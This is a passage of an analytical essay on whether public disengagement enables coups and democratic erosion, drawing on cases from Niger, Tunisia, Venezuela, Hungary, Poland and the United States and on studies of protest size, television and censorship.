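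Many people who did not defend Bazoum must have approved of his removal. Tchiani blamed the government for corruption and for failing to contain jihadist insurgents, complaints that many in Niger shared. But anyone who had seen guards fire on the first march had reason to be afraid, and others may have cared little who governed.

Support of this kind can fade. allAfrica reports that insurgents have since expanded their attacks and that nearly 2,000 soldiers and civilians were killed or injured in 2025. Tchiani has extended his rule to at least 2030 and dissolved all political parties. On 29 August 2026, junior officers and frontline soldiers turned on him and attacked sensitive sites in the capital. State television went off the air for just over an hour. According to a diplomat in Ehigiator's *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (2026), the presidential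 guard then recaptured an air base with Russian help. Powell and Thyne (2026) provisionally added the event to their list of coup attempts.

Citizens gathered in Niamey the next day to show support for the junta (*Niger : mobilisation à Niamey en soutien au CNSP et à la Refondation*, Nigerdiaspora, 2026). The fighting was already over, so the rally cannot have affected the result. It is also weak evidence of public opinion, because opponents of the government may no longer have a party.

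### Tunisia's vanishing voters

In Tunisia, the president carried out the takeover himself. On 25 July 2021, Kais Saied, who had won almost 73% of the vote two years earlier, dismissed the prime minister and suspended parliament, and soldiers shut the parliament building. Thousands broke a curfew to celebrate, while the speaker of parliament, Rached Ghannouchi, protested outside the locked gates with a small group of supporters. In a poll by the Tunisian firm Emrhod Consulting later that week, 87% of respondents backed Saied's measures.

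Most of those who did nothing to stop Saied therefore seem to have approved. They had seen years of high unemployment, a badly managed pandemic and a parliament known for its quarrels, and many thought he was rescuing the country from its politicians.

Participation then collapsed. About 30% of registered voters took part in the July 2022 referendum on Saied's new constitution, which gave the president much greater powers. Almost 95% of those who voted approved it. Turnout at the parliamentary election that December was 11%, down from 42% in 2019. In October 2024 Saied won a second term with about 91% of the vote against two opponents, one of whom was in prison. Turnout was 29%, down from 49% in the first round in 2019.

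The percentages exaggerate the fall in turnout because the authorities had automatically added more than two million people to the electoral roll before the referendum. Even so, votes in parliamentary elections dropped from about 2.9 million to about 1 million. The main opposition parties boycotted both votes in 2022, so some people stayed away in protest. Others saw no point in choosing a parliament with so little power, and some had presumably stopped caring.

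Turnout in parliamentary elections had also fallen before the takeover, from 68% in 2014 to 42% in 2019. That drop may have reflected the same anger with politicians that later made Saied's move so popular. If so, describing the public as apathetic would hide why people welcomed a strongman.

### What happens after the shooting stops

Crowds may have more effect on the government that follows a coup than on the coup itself. In *Clouds with silver linings*, Dahl and Gleditsch (2023) tracked countries' scores from 1950 to 2019 on Polity, a scale from −10 (full autocracy) to 10 (full democracy). They counted a country as mobilised if it had a nonviolent campaign for regime change with more than 1,000 participants. About 13% of coup attempts occurred in the same calendar year as such a campaign, and about 40% within a four-year window of one.

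Their model assumes that the effects of both coups and campaigns halve every two years. It compares each country with itself at other times and adjusts for income, economic growth, armed conflict and several other factors. Adding up its estimates for countries that were not already democracies gives the following changes in the Polity score in the year of the events:

| | No mobilisation | Mobilisation |
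|---|---|---|
| **No coup** | 0 | +1.1 |
| **Failed coup** | about 0 | +2.3 |
| **Successful coup** | −1.0 | +1.7 |

Dahl and Gleditsch attribute the pattern to the threats a leader faces. A coup exposes divisions within the regime, and a leader who also faces mass protests may need to offer elections to survive. Without the protests, he can concentrate on buying off or purging his rivals. In Portugal in 1974, the officers who overthrew the dictatorship had not set out to create a democracy. Huge demonstrations followed, and anti-communist rallies the next year strengthened the moderates within the army.

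The benefit is much smaller once democracies are included. In that wider sample, the score rises by about 0.1 after a successful coup with mobilisation, compared with a fall of 1.2 without it. These campaigns aimed to change the regime and did not necessarily oppose the coup, so the figures don't show what happens when citizens defend an elected government.

Dahl and colleagues examined pro-democracy campaigns from 1900 to 2019 and found that they made a transition to democracy more likely only between the early 1980s and the mid-2010s. The peak in the campaigns' effect would flatten noticeably only if more than 20 of the successful campaigns from the best years had failed. The recent decline is somewhat less certain, since turning about ten failures after 2010 into successes would remove much of it. A general loss of interest in politics is unlikely to explain the decline, because many people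 still protest. Rulers may have become better at surviving protest, or foreign pressure on them may have eased.

### The 3.5% figure

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan studied campaigns to overthrow governments or win territorial independence. Chenoweth noticed that no government in their data had withstood a movement that mobilised at least 3.5% of the population at its peak, which in the United States would be more than 11 million people. The 3.5% figure is the best-known number in this field, and one organizer described it as "kind of a golden rule" among activists in Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025).

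Chenoweth (2024), in *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule*, has since called the 3.5% figure a tendency, not a law. Bahrain's uprising of 2011 to 2014 failed although more than 6% of the population took part at its peak, and most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%. Organisation, momentum and strategy probably matter about as much as size and often come before it, so a movement that fills the streets without building wider support might still lose.

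*The 3.5% fallacy* (Politics Outdoors, 2025) asks what circumstances allow so many people to protest peacefully. A government that cannot or will not prevent such a protest may already be weak, in which case the crowd is partly a symptom of the government's coming defeat. Crowds are also hard to count. Police put the crowd outside South Korea's parliament on 14 December 2024 at about 200,000, while the organisers claimed about two million. Those estimates are 0.4% and almost 4% of the population, so the protest was either far below the 3.5% threshold or just above it.

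The research behind the figure is also disputed. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalysed Chenoweth and Stephan's claim that nonviolent campaigns do much better than violent ones. They found misreported results, and estimates that changed when they made modest, reasonable adjustments to the statistical models. They concluded that the data do not clearly support the claim, though they did not find that nonviolence backfires. Their criticism concerns peaceful versus violent methods, so it leaves open whether larger movements do better than smaller ones.

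The threshold doesn't help much in judging resistance to a coup. Movements to topple a government can grow over months, while opponents of a coup may have only one night to act. The strike against Kapp involved up to 20% of Germany's population. Even if the Moscow crowd numbered 100,000, it was only about 0.03% of the Soviet population, but it stood between the soldiers and the building they had to take.

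### Coups that nobody attempts

All of these studies share a problem, because plotters choose when to strike. Capozza argues in *When Coups Win* (2026) that they act as soon as their prospects justify the risk, so the success rate of coups reflects the risks plotters will accept more than it reflects the governments they attack. This could explain why the rate stays near one-half even when attempts become much rarer.

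The reasoning takes one line of algebra. Let *p* be the chance of success, *G* what the plotters gain if they win and *L* what they lose if they fail. They will strike only if *pG* is greater than (1 − *p*)*L*, which means that

*p* > *L* / (*G* + *L*).

They need a better than 50% chance of winning if losing is as bad as winning is good, and a better than 75% chance if losing is three times as bad.

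Five hypothetical groups of officers in countries with passive publics have chances of success of 41%, 51%, 61%, 71% and 81%. If each group would lose as much from failure as it would gain from success, only the four with better-than-even chances attempt a coup, and on average 2.64 succeed, a rate of 66%. If a more engaged public cut every group's chances by 20 percentage points, only the last two groups would attempt a coup, and on average 1.12 would succeed, a rate of 56%. Engagement would prevent more than half of the successful coups, mostly by deterring two groups from trying, but a researcher who looked only at attempts would see the success rate fall by just ten points.

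Johnson and Thyne's results suggest that coup plotters pay attention to the public, since protest against a government seems to have encouraged them. They might also take note of a public that had shown it would defend an elected government. Zunes thinks the success of civil resistance movements may be one reason coups have become less common, because plotters need more people and resources to take and hold power. But he also points to the end of the Cold War and the spread of democracy, and the fall in the number of coups does not show which of these was responsible.

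Capozza gives the public little weight because, in his model, only arms, command and closeness to the centre of power matter, and a larger number of unarmed people adds nothing. Officers can also deter one another. *Coordination, Learning, and Coups* presents a model in which officers may hold back after a regime survives an attempt, however dissatisfied they become, because each expects that no one else will rebel. A country could therefore go decades without a coup even if its citizens ignored politics completely.

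Records of failed plots help only a little, because the Cline Center's registry includes only conspiracies that came to light. Officers who discussed a coup but dropped the idea because they expected the unions to resist left no record. A fair comparison of engaged and apathetic publics would therefore have to cover how often plotters attempted coups, as well as how often they succeeded.

The same problem affects the famous cases of resistance. Kapp in Berlin, the Soviet plotters in Moscow and Yoon in Seoul all went ahead, so they presumably expected less opposition than they met. If they had foreseen it, they might not have acted, and there would be no attempts to include in studies of how the public stops a takeover.

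## Do citizens disengage before elected leaders dismantle democracy?

An elected leader can seize power in steps, many of them legal, and wait for a good moment before each one, whereas coup plotters risk everything in a few hours. Nord and colleagues counted 44 countries moving towards autocracy in 2025 and 18 moving towards democracy. The number moving towards autocracy was 45 in 2024 and 12 in 2005.

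A general loss of interest in politics should matter more when elected leaders dismantle democracy than it does in a coup, but it can help explain the dismantling only if it comes first.

### A hundred taken five at a time

Suppose a citizen values her political freedoms at 100 and counts the lost pay and risk of arrest from resisting as a loss of 10. A coup would take all 100 at once, so she should resist if she thinks resistance has more than a 10% chance of saving them. If a prime minister instead takes 5 at a time, in twenty steps, the citizen has less reason to resist any one step, because she would lose 10 to save 5 even if she were certain to block it.

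She would think differently if she knew that nineteen more steps were coming. But each one looks like an ordinary reform, and most reforms are not the start of a dictatorship. If she sees a 5% chance that the rest will follow, the first step puts

5 + (0.05 × 95) = 9.75

at stake, slightly less than the cost of resisting. If she sees a 10% chance, the figure is 14.5, and resisting makes sense if she is fairly confident of success. Someone who follows politics will probably spot the pattern sooner than someone who doesn't, but she could read the news every day and still sensibly stay at home for the first few steps.

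Small steps also leave people without an obvious time or place to gather. Yoon's decree brought thousands of South Koreans to parliament the same night. When Hungary lowered the retirement age for judges from 70 to 62 in 2012, many senior judges lost their posts, but their supporters had no obvious place to gather.

Waiting is risky, though. According to Cebul, a leader's first re-election campaign is often the turning point. If he wins, erosion is likely to continue, and it becomes harder to reverse the further it goes.

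### Are the young giving up on democracy?

*The Democratic Disconnect* (Foa and Mounk, 2016) is the best-known warning that citizens were losing faith in democracy. It uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries the same questions every few years. Asked to rate from 1 to 10 how essential it was to live in a democracy, 72% of Americans born before the Second World War chose 10, compared with about 30% of those born since 1980. The share of Americans who thought army rule would be a good thing rose from one in sixteen in 1995 to one in six.

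Foa and Mounk also found a widening "political apathy gap". Between 1990 and 2010, the share of Americans aged 16 to 35 who said they were interested in politics fell from 53% to 41%, while among older Americans it rose from 63% to 67%. In six European countries, interest fell from 48% to 38% among the young and stayed at 52% among older people. Overall interest held steady at around 60% in the United States and 50% in Europe, so averages across all ages would have hidden the change. Young Americans weren't making up for their lower interest by protesting more. One in fifteen had joined a demonstration in the past year, compared with one in eleven baby-boomers.

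Several experts disputed this reading of the surveys in the *Online Exchange on “Democratic Deconsolidation”* (2018), hosted on the website of the Journal of Democracy, which had published the original reading. The political scientist Erik Voeten objected that the most striking figure counts only people who chose 10. If 42 in every 100 people moved from 10 to 9, the share choosing 10 would fall from 72% to 30%, but the average score would fall by less than half a point. Real answers were more spread out, but the measure can exaggerate a loss of enthusiasm in this way.

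In *The Danger of Deconsolidation* (2016), Ronald Inglehart agreed that faith in democracy had declined but thought much of the change reflected recent events in the United States. Foa and Mounk (2017) replied that they saw a similar difference between generations in every longstanding democracy. But their data on how essential people found democracy began in 2005, so they could not show what the pre-war generation would have said at 25.

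Most of these figures concern approval of democracy, and only the apathy gap concerns interest in politics.

### Does public support keep democracies alive?

If people's attachment to democracy protects it, countries with more support should later do better than countries with less. Claassen (2019), in *Does Public Support Help Democracy Survive?*, tested this by combining 3,765 national results from 1,390 surveys into a yearly estimate of support for each of 135 countries, covering up to 29 years. He then examined whether support in one year predicted the next year's score on V-Dem's liberal democracy index, which he scaled from 0 to 100. His basic model was

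*D*ₜ = 1.141*D*ₜ₋₁ − 0.163*D*ₜ₋₂ + 0.264*S*ₜ₋₁ + other factors,

where *D* is the democracy score, *S* is public support in standard deviations, and the other factors include income, economic growth and the state of democracy in the region.

An increase of one standard deviation in support adds only about a quarter of a point the following year. But each year's score depends heavily on earlier scores, so the gains build up. If support stays at the higher level for good, democracy eventually rises by

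0.264 ÷ (1 − 1.141 + 0.163) = 0.264 ÷ 0.022 = 12 points,

with about half of the increase in the first thirty years. Small errors matter a great deal here, because the divisor is so close to zero. If it were 0.032 instead of 0.022, the total would be about 8 points. Claassen's own margin of error ran from 6 to 20. He found the effect in democracies but no reliable sign of it in autocracies.

Claassen's model treated his estimates of support as exact, although he had to fill gaps between surveys in almost every country. In *Democracy, Public Support, and Measurement Uncertainty*, Tai, Hu and Solt (2022) repeated the analysis with a range of plausible values for each estimate, and the effect was no longer statistically significant. When they added about a third more survey data, the estimated effect became more precise and moved closer to zero.

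Tai and colleagues think this strengthens the case that elites drive short-term changes in democracy, though public support may still matter over the long run. They also doubt that the usual survey questions measure the right thing, since respondents don't have to weigh democracy against other things they want, as they did in Graham and Svolik's experiment.

Changes in democracy could also affect public support for it. A companion article, Claassen's *In the Mood for Democracy?* (2019), found that support rises when democracy declines and falls when it advances. That would be encouraging, since it suggests that people respond to threats to democracy. But Tai and colleagues found that this effect also disappeared once they allowed for uncertainty. Since both of Claassen's articles measure support for democracy, neither shows what happens when people lose interest in politics.

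### Turnout and civic life before the damage

Turnout is a cruder measure of interest, but the data go back further. Foa and Mounk note that turnout has fallen in virtually all established democracies since the 1960s, while party membership has plummeted. Because the decline happened almost everywhere, it cannot by itself explain why democracy eroded in Hungary but not in Denmark.

Turnout trends before democratic erosion are also mixed. In Venezuela, turnout at presidential elections fell from about 82% in 1988 to 64% in 1998, when Hugo Chávez first won. In Hungary, first-round turnout fell from about 70% in 2002 to 64% in 2010, when Orbán returned to power. In the United States, turnout rose from about 55% of eligible voters in 2000 to roughly 65% in 2024.

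Even where turnout fell first, apathy may not have caused what followed. Compulsory voting in Venezuela lapsed in the 1990s, and the country had also been through years of economic decline, deadly riots and two attempted coups, one led by Chávez. As in Tunisia, anger with the old parties could explain both the lower turnout and the appeal of an outsider. Cebul considers bad government a common driver of democratic erosion, because it discredits the whole political establishment.

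The evidence for civic organisations is somewhat better. Cebul cites cross-national research that associates strong civil society with democratic survival, including a study of parties and civil society by Michael Bernhard and colleagues. He also cites V-Dem data showing that strong pro-democracy movements played a critical role in recent reversals of democratic erosion.

But this association doesn't establish which came first. Nord and colleagues found that 30 of the 44 governments moving towards autocracy in 2025 were increasingly repressing civil society, up from 22 of 45 a year earlier. After a few years of such repression, a country would have fewer active organisations even if its citizens had been engaged at the start. Strong civic groups may also flourish because the courts and police already protect them, so those institutions could deserve some of the credit. Clubs can also spread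 an extremist movement rather than resist it, as choirs and gymnastics clubs did in Weimar Germany.

### The election Venezuela's opposition left

Chávez's opponents were very active. In April 2002, after an enormous march in Caracas, military officers removed him from office, but loyal soldiers and crowds of his supporters brought him back two days later. That December a strike shut down much of the oil industry for about two months. In 2004 the opposition forced a referendum on whether to remove him, and about 59% of voters chose to keep him.

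In December 2005, Venezuela's main opposition parties withdrew from the legislative election days before the vote, saying they did not trust the electoral authorities to keep ballots secret. Only about 25% of registered voters voted, and Chávez's allies won all 167 seats. But Venezuelans had not lost interest in politics. A year later, when the opposition ran a candidate for president, about 75% voted, and Chávez won with 63%.

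The boycott made it easier for Chávez to consolidate power. Cebul, drawing on political scientist Laura Gamboa's work, argues that a boycott may signal that a government is illegitimate but also gives it control of the legislature. The failed coup and strike had already given Chávez an excuse to purge the army and the state oil company. The assembly elected in 2005 then passed a new electoral law. When the opposition ran again in 2010, it won almost as many votes as Chávez's party but only about two-fifths of the seats.

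High turnout couldn't save Venezuela's democracy later. In 2015 about 74% voted and the opposition won a large majority in the assembly, but the courts and the government of Chávez's successor, Nicolás Maduro, stripped the assembly of its powers. By 2025 Venezuela was among the lowest-scoring countries in the world on V-Dem's index. Chávez's opponents had cared from the beginning, but they used their most drastic methods while he was still popular, and by the time they won an election, winning was no longer enough to protect democracy.

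### Hungary's full polling stations

Orbán's party won two-thirds of the seats in parliament four times in a row. The last column of this table multiplies turnout by the party's share of the vote to estimate how much of the whole electorate chose it:

| Election | Turnout | Vote for Orbán's party | Rough share of all eligible voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2010** | 64% | 53% | 34% |
| **2014** | 62% | 45% | 28% |
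| **2018** | 70% | 49% | 35% |
| **2022** | 70% | 54% | 38% |

The 2014 Hungarian result best supports the argument from apathy. Almost four in ten eligible voters did not vote, and Orbán's party won enough seats to change the constitution by itself with the support of little more than a quarter of the electorate. But Orbán had already rewritten the electoral rules, and his opponents split their votes among a left-wing alliance, the far-right party Jobbik and a small green party. Together these won about 51% of the vote, but the left and the far right were never likely to govern together.

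Turnout rose by about eight percentage points in 2018, and Orbán's party did better. Many of the returning voters must have voted for him, or at least replaced supporters he had lost. In 2022 six opposition parties, including Jobbik, finally ran together and won only about 34% of the vote. Cebul calls Hungary the quintessential polarised society, where Orbán could break democratic norms without losing much of his base. By 2022 he had governed for twelve years, and a majority of those who voted still chose him, although they saw his record largely through media that his allies controlled.

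In 2026, when turnout reached 79%, Orbán lost to a new party led by Péter Magyar, who had belonged to Orbán's political circle until 2024. Magyar didn't carry the reputation of the parties that had governed before 2010, which may have made it easier for disappointed Orbán supporters to switch. Higher turnout probably helped him, but nothing in Hungary's earlier elections suggests it would have been enough without a candidate those voters could accept.

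### Marching through the fastest decline

The United States had unusually high voter turnout before its recent democratic erosion, and some of its largest protests have taken place during that erosion. Cebul reports that more than a million people joined demonstrations on 5 April 2025, less than three months into Donald Trump's second term. Millions took part in the "No Kings" protests of 14 June and 18 October. The October protests consisted of more than 2,500 events, some of them in conservative areas that rarely see demonstrations. Organisers estimated that nearly seven million people attended, or about 2% of the population.

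Over the same year, V-Dem's liberal democracy score for the country fell by 24%, and its rank dropped from 20th to 51st out of 179. Nord and colleagues note that a comparable decline took more than four years under Orbán and about a decade under Erdoğan. Congress's power to restrain the president suffered the worst damage, with its score falling from 0.86 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1. Congress's Republican majority mostly chose not to use its powers against a Republican president.

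This decline provoked large protests. They failed to stop it, but nobody knows how far it would have gone without them. Federal judges suspended or reversed many of the administration's measures, though often months later. Protesters had no quick way to change what Congress did, because most Republican members had more to fear from their own party's voters than from protesters.

Many people kept quiet out of fear rather than indifference. Cebul describes chief executives who privately resented Trump's tariffs but avoided criticising him for fear of retaliation, and foreign students who risked detention for political speech. But in November 2025 he judged that repression was too limited to contain the movement. Repression grew harsher in early 2026, when a federal immigration crackdown in Minneapolis and St Paul led to more than 4,000 arrests and two fatal shootings, as Nord and colleagues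 report.

Cebul considered the opposition's divisions a bigger obstacle than repression. The Democratic Party was historically unpopular, and many activists thought its leaders too timid or corrupt to trust. But more than 40% of Americans called themselves independents and 35% of the electorate had not voted in 2024, so the opposition had many people to win over. V-Dem reassesses election quality only in election years. Its experts judged the 2024 elections free and fair, and its 2025 score does not cover the November 2026 midterms.

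### When movements succeed

Cebul lists Ecuador, Georgia, Guatemala, Slovakia and South Korea among the countries where nonviolent movements delayed or reversed democratic erosion. In Guatemala, an Indigenous movement stopped officials from overturning Bernardo Arévalo's victory in the 2023 presidential election. Movements struggled or failed in El Salvador, Hong Kong, Israel, Nicaragua, Nigeria and Venezuela, among other places.

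He identifies three obstacles. The most familiar is repression, which governments have become better at, often using tax rules, funding laws and spyware instead of police violence. The second is that movements need a broad coalition, which is hard to build against a popular leader or in a polarised country. El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, for example, has jailed more than 80,000 people in a crackdown on gangs, and won re-election in 2024 with over 80% of the vote. The third is that protest can damage the institutions it is meant to protect, as happened in Thailand in 2006, when demonstrations against an elected prime minister ended in a coup.

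These obstacles explain why a movement can fail even when many people are willing to take risks for it. Cebul recommends that activists work with political parties, use whatever power they still have in courts and parliaments, and concentrate on winning the next election. He thinks this worked in Colombia, Brazil and Poland.

Some of the successes have not lasted. Georgian protesters made their government withdraw a law against foreign-funded organisations in 2023, but it passed a similar one the next year. Nord and colleagues now count Georgia and Slovakia among the countries moving towards autocracy, and have put Ecuador on a watchlist. Cebul chose his cases to illustrate an argument, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate.

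Nord and colleagues identify five countries that are recovering from erosion and never stopped being democracies: Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland. Elections were the turning point in all of them except Lesotho, where the prime minister's own party forced him out.

### Poland's missing voters

Of these countries, Poland offers the strongest support for the view that disengagement helps leaders who erode democracy. In 2015 the nationalist Law and Justice party won 38% of the vote on a turnout of about 51%. Cebul points out that only 18.6% of eligible voters supported the party, yet it gained an absolute majority in parliament. Its government then took control of the public broadcaster and much of the judiciary.

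Eight years later turnout was about 74%. Law and Justice received 7.6 million votes, nearly two million more than in 2015, but lost its majority because over six million more people voted. Some of them had probably paid little attention to politics in 2015. Others may have followed it but seen no great danger in either main party, and the youngest had been children. In 2020 a court dominated by the party's appointees had imposed a near-total ban on abortion, which brought huge crowds onto the streets.

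But a weak opposition had also helped Law and Justice in 2015. Poland gives no seats to parties that win less than 5% of the vote or alliances that win less than 8%. That year, an alliance of left-wing parties narrowly missed its threshold, and about a sixth of all votes went to lists that won no seats. In 2023 the main opposition parties ran on three separate lists. All three cleared the thresholds, and the parties then governed together.

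Polarisation is a better explanation than apathy for why leaders keep their supporters while breaking the rules. In *Democracy's Troubles Should Be No Surprise* (2026), Berman argues that rich democracies, especially the United States, have lost the overlapping loyalties that once softened political conflict. Americans who disagree about one subject now tend to disagree about most others, and they tend to live among people who share their views.

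Polarisation is less useful for explaining when erosion stops. Poland was still bitterly divided in 2023, as Hungary was in 2026, but in both countries the opposition turned discontent into a parliamentary majority. Brazil also remains deeply polarised, but President Jair Bolsonaro lost the 2022 election to a candidate backed by nine parties. The strength of the opposition therefore fits the record best, while apathy contributes less and to a degree that varies by country.

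However, it is easy to call an opposition strong after it has won. Hungary's six-party alliance looked like the broad coalition that Cebul recommends, but it lost by about twenty points. An opposition also needs leaders and policies that attract people who would otherwise vote for the government or stay at home. Some of the apathy that seems to help a ruler may exist because voters have nobody worth voting for.

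## What television, the internet and censorship did to political engagement

Voters may also stay at home because they would rather do something more enjoyable. Tocqueville worried in 1840 that small private pleasures would draw citizens out of public life, and far more such pleasures are available now. Television, broadband and mobile internet reached some places years before others, so researchers have been able to study how their arrival affected political engagement.

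### How a hill can stand in for an experiment

Comparing heavy viewers with light viewers proves little, because people who already found politics dull may watch more television. Handing out television sets at random would solve this problem, and a natural experiment approximates that. Suppose two villages have similar incomes, schools and voting records, but a hill blocks the television signal to one of them. Over ten years, turnout falls from 70% to 64% in the village with television and from 70% to 68% in the village without it. Factors that affected both villages presumably account for 2 points of the larger fall, and television for the other 4.

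The comparison fails if the villages differed in some other way, for example if young people were leaving only one of them. Researchers can check whether the villages differed before the signal came and adjust for differences in income or education, but they cannot prove that nothing else changed afterwards.

### American television and local elections

In the United States, the timing of television's arrival was partly a bureaucratic accident. The government licensed commercial television in July 1941, stopped the construction of new stations during the Second World War, and issued no new licences between September 1948 and April 1952 because stations were interfering with one another. Gentzkow (2006), in *Television and Voter Turnout*, used the resulting delays to compare about 3,000 counties.

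Big, rich cities got television first, and their politics may have been changing for other reasons. But their television signals also reached nearby rural counties. Newton County, Indiana, with 27 people per square mile, received the same stations as Chicago's Cook County, with 4,726. Gentzkow could therefore compare rural counties that happened to be near a large city with similar ones that got television years later.

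Turnout fell more where television came earlier, mainly in the congressional elections held midway between presidential ones. The totals in this table are percentage points of turnout outside the South:

| | Midterm elections | Presidential years |
|---|---|---|
| **Fall due to television by 1970, main estimate** | 5.6 | 3.1 |
| **Range across Gentzkow's models** | 4.1 to 9.5 | 1.3 to 6.2 |
| **Total fall from the 1950s to the 1980s and 1990s** | 11 | 13 |

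On the main estimate, television explains half the decline in midterm turnout and about a quarter of the decline in presidential years. But the range is wide, and in the basic model the presidential effect could be due to chance. Gentzkow urges a great deal of caution about the size of these effects.

Matthew Gentzkow thinks television lowered turnout by crowding out political information. In 1950, households with a set already watched for more than four hours a day, but the evening news on the main networks lasted only fifteen minutes until 1963. In a survey from the 1952 election, respondents in counties with television were about 11 percentage points less likely to have read about the campaign in a newspaper and 28 points less likely to have heard about it on the radio. Among those who had voted for a House candidate, people in television counties were 34 points less likely to be able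 to name that candidate. That last estimate is very imprecise, with a confidence interval of about 13 to 55 points, and it comes from a single survey.

These Americans had stopped coming across politics because they preferred television to newspapers. They probably had not decided that it was unimportant. But ignorance and mild indifference are hard to separate here, since anyone strongly interested in their local race could still have read about it.

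Other broadcasts raised turnout. David Strömberg found that radio increased turnout in elections for governor during the New Deal of the 1930s. Gentzkow suggests that radio carried more politics than television, and that people could listen to it while reading the newspaper. Television could also raise turnout when it offered useful news. Oberholzer and Waldfogel found that more Hispanic Americans voted where local stations broadcast news in Spanish.

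### Berlusconi's cartoons and soap operas

Italy provides a purer test of the effect of entertainment, because Silvio Berlusconi's television network, Mediaset, broadcast no news programmes until 1991. It grew in the early 1980s by buying local stations, and it showed soap operas, cartoons, sport and quiz shows. Its signal reached about half of Italians in 1985 and 98% by the end of 1990. Berlusconi entered politics only in late 1993, so he is unlikely to have chosen the early transmitters with elections in mind.

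Durante, Pinotti and Tesei (2017), in *The Political Legacy of Entertainment TV*, calculated how strong the 1985 signal was in each municipality and how strong it would have been without mountains in the way. They then compared places within the same small area whose reception differed because of the terrain. Where the signal was one standard deviation stronger, Berlusconi's party, Forza Italia, won about 0.85 percentage points more of the vote in 1994. The advantage lasted until 2008, although everyone had received the same channels since 1990. By 2013 it had disappeared, but the same places gave about half a percentage point more of the vote to the Five Star Movement, a new anti-establishment party led by a former comedian.

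The clearest sign of apathy is among Italians who were under ten in 1985. Where the television signal was one standard deviation stronger, they were about 13 percentage points less likely to be interested in politics as adults, with a confidence interval of about 4 to 22 points. They were also 10 points less likely to belong to a voluntary association, and they scored lower on reading and arithmetic tests. Durante and his colleagues think watching television as children may have taken time from reading and group activities.

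But this cannot explain Berlusconi's first victory, because the oldest of these children were only just reaching voting age in 1994. The other group that moved strongly towards him was people aged 55 or older in 1985. Durante and colleagues found no clear loss of political interest among them. These older viewers had grown attached to Mediaset's channels and went on to watch its news, which favoured Berlusconi, so propaganda explains their shift better than apathy does.

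Turnout did not fall in the places that got Mediaset early, and in 2013 it was slightly higher there. People can evidently lose interest in politics and keep voting, so the turnout figures would not have shown the change in the children.

### Broadband, withdrawal and return

A few years later, Italians began to get fast internet connections. The cost of supplying a town depended on its position in the old telephone network, which engineers had laid out for voice calls. In *Politics 2.0*, Campante, Durante and Sobbrio (2018) used these differences in cost to study political participation between 1996 and 2013.

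Broadband lowered turnout in Italian parliamentary elections up to 2008, but this effect later largely reversed. In the meantime, the affected towns produced more local protest groups, which organised online, and more of their people voted in national referendums that the main parties largely opposed. The protest groups came together as the Five Star Movement, which won about a quarter of the national vote in 2013. A study that ended in 2008 would have missed the recovery in turnout and supported the view that convenience makes people passive.

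Campante and his colleagues describe this as turning "exit" back into "voice", borrowing the economist Albert Hirschman's terms for leaving an organisation and complaining to it. Many of the people who stopped voting were resigned. They had given up on the parties but not on politics, and they came back when somebody offered them a party they liked.

### Soap operas behind the Berlin Wall

Unlike those Italians, East Germans were not free to start a party. But most of them could watch West German television, which reported on the East German government's failings every night, and many scholars believed that these broadcasts had weakened communist rule.

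Hills and distance kept West German television from reaching the area around Dresden, in the south-east of East Germany, which other East Germans called the "valley of the clueless". *Opium for the Masses* (Kern and Hainmueller, 2009) uses a survey that an East German institute conducted between November 1988 and February 1989. Its 3,564 respondents were mostly students, apprentices and young workers. About two-thirds of respondents in the Dresden district never watched West German television, compared with less than 2% elsewhere.

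People who watched and people who did not expressed almost the same support for the regime. That comparison is misleading, because those who disliked the government were probably keener to tune in. Kern and Hainmueller therefore compared everyone in the Dresden district with everyone elsewhere, and divided the gap in support by the gap in viewing. Viewing was about 66 percentage points more common outside Dresden. If average support was 0.14 points higher there, watching would have raised it by

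0.14 ÷ 0.66 ≈ 0.21 points.

Western television made young people slightly more supportive of a communist government, with most estimates of the effect between 0.15 and 0.26 points on a four-point scale.

The most likely reason is that they watched it for fun. It made them noticeably happier with how they could spend their free time, by about 0.4 on a five-point scale. It may also have made West Germany less appealing to them by showing them crime and unemployment, but that effect was smaller and could be due to chance.

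Kern and Hainmueller's result depends heavily on one district, which might have been unusual in some other way. They found the same pattern in an earlier survey, but it included only 167 respondents from Greifswald, a north-eastern town with poor reception. They also examined applications to emigrate, which people could lose their jobs for submitting. Between 1985 and 1988, counties in the Dresden district with no reception averaged 6.0 new applications a year per 1,000 residents, compared with 2.8 in counties with at least some reception.

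In Weissenberg, where residents had illegally put up a satellite dish, the mayor and local party officials pleaded to keep it. They reported that people had become more positive about the regime and had withdrawn all their applications to leave the country. The officials had good reason to exaggerate because they wanted to keep the dish, but the party leadership largely legalised private dishes in August 1988.

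West German television covered the protests that broke out the following year, but it does not seem to have helped them spread, according to a study by Kern described in The Monkey Cage's *Did Western Broadcasting Help Spur the East German Revolution?* (2011). Crabtree, Darmofal and Kern, in *How did West German TV affect East German protests?*, also found no evidence that it had mobilised people. The government still fell, even though people who watched West German television had been more content than those who did not.

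### Fear, friction and flooding

In *Censored* (2018), the political scientist Margaret Roberts separated three methods that governments use to keep people from political information:

- **Fear** deters people from writing or reading something by threatening to punish them.
- **Friction** makes information slower, more expensive or more troublesome to reach, for example by blocking a website that people can still open with special software.
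- **Flooding** buries information under other material, such as official good news or celebrity gossip.

Censorship through fear works only if people know about the threat, but a threat also reveals that somebody has something to hide. Roberts argues that China therefore reserves fear mainly for journalists, activists and other prominent people, and relies on friction and flooding for everyone else. With friction, a user whose page loads slowly may blame her connection and look at something else. As for flooding, Gary King, Jennifer Pan and Roberts estimated in 2017 that the Chinese government was fabricating about 448 million social media posts a year. Most praised the country or changed the subject, and few argued with critics.

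Friction and flooding stop only people who do not want the information very much. Let *v* be the value that a citizen expects to get from political news, *c* the trouble of finding it, and *e* the enjoyment she gives up by not doing something else. She will read it if

*v* > *c* + *e*.

Censorship raises *c*, and good television raises *e*. If *v* is 3, *c* is 2 and *e* is 4, she stays away. She would stay away even if removing censorship reduced *c* to 0, because *v* would still be less than *e*.

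### Free access in Beijing

Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested what happens when *c* falls almost to zero. Between 2015 and 2017, they randomly assigned 1,400 university students in Beijing either to keep using the censored internet or to receive free tools to bypass the censorship (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*). The free access lasted 18 months.

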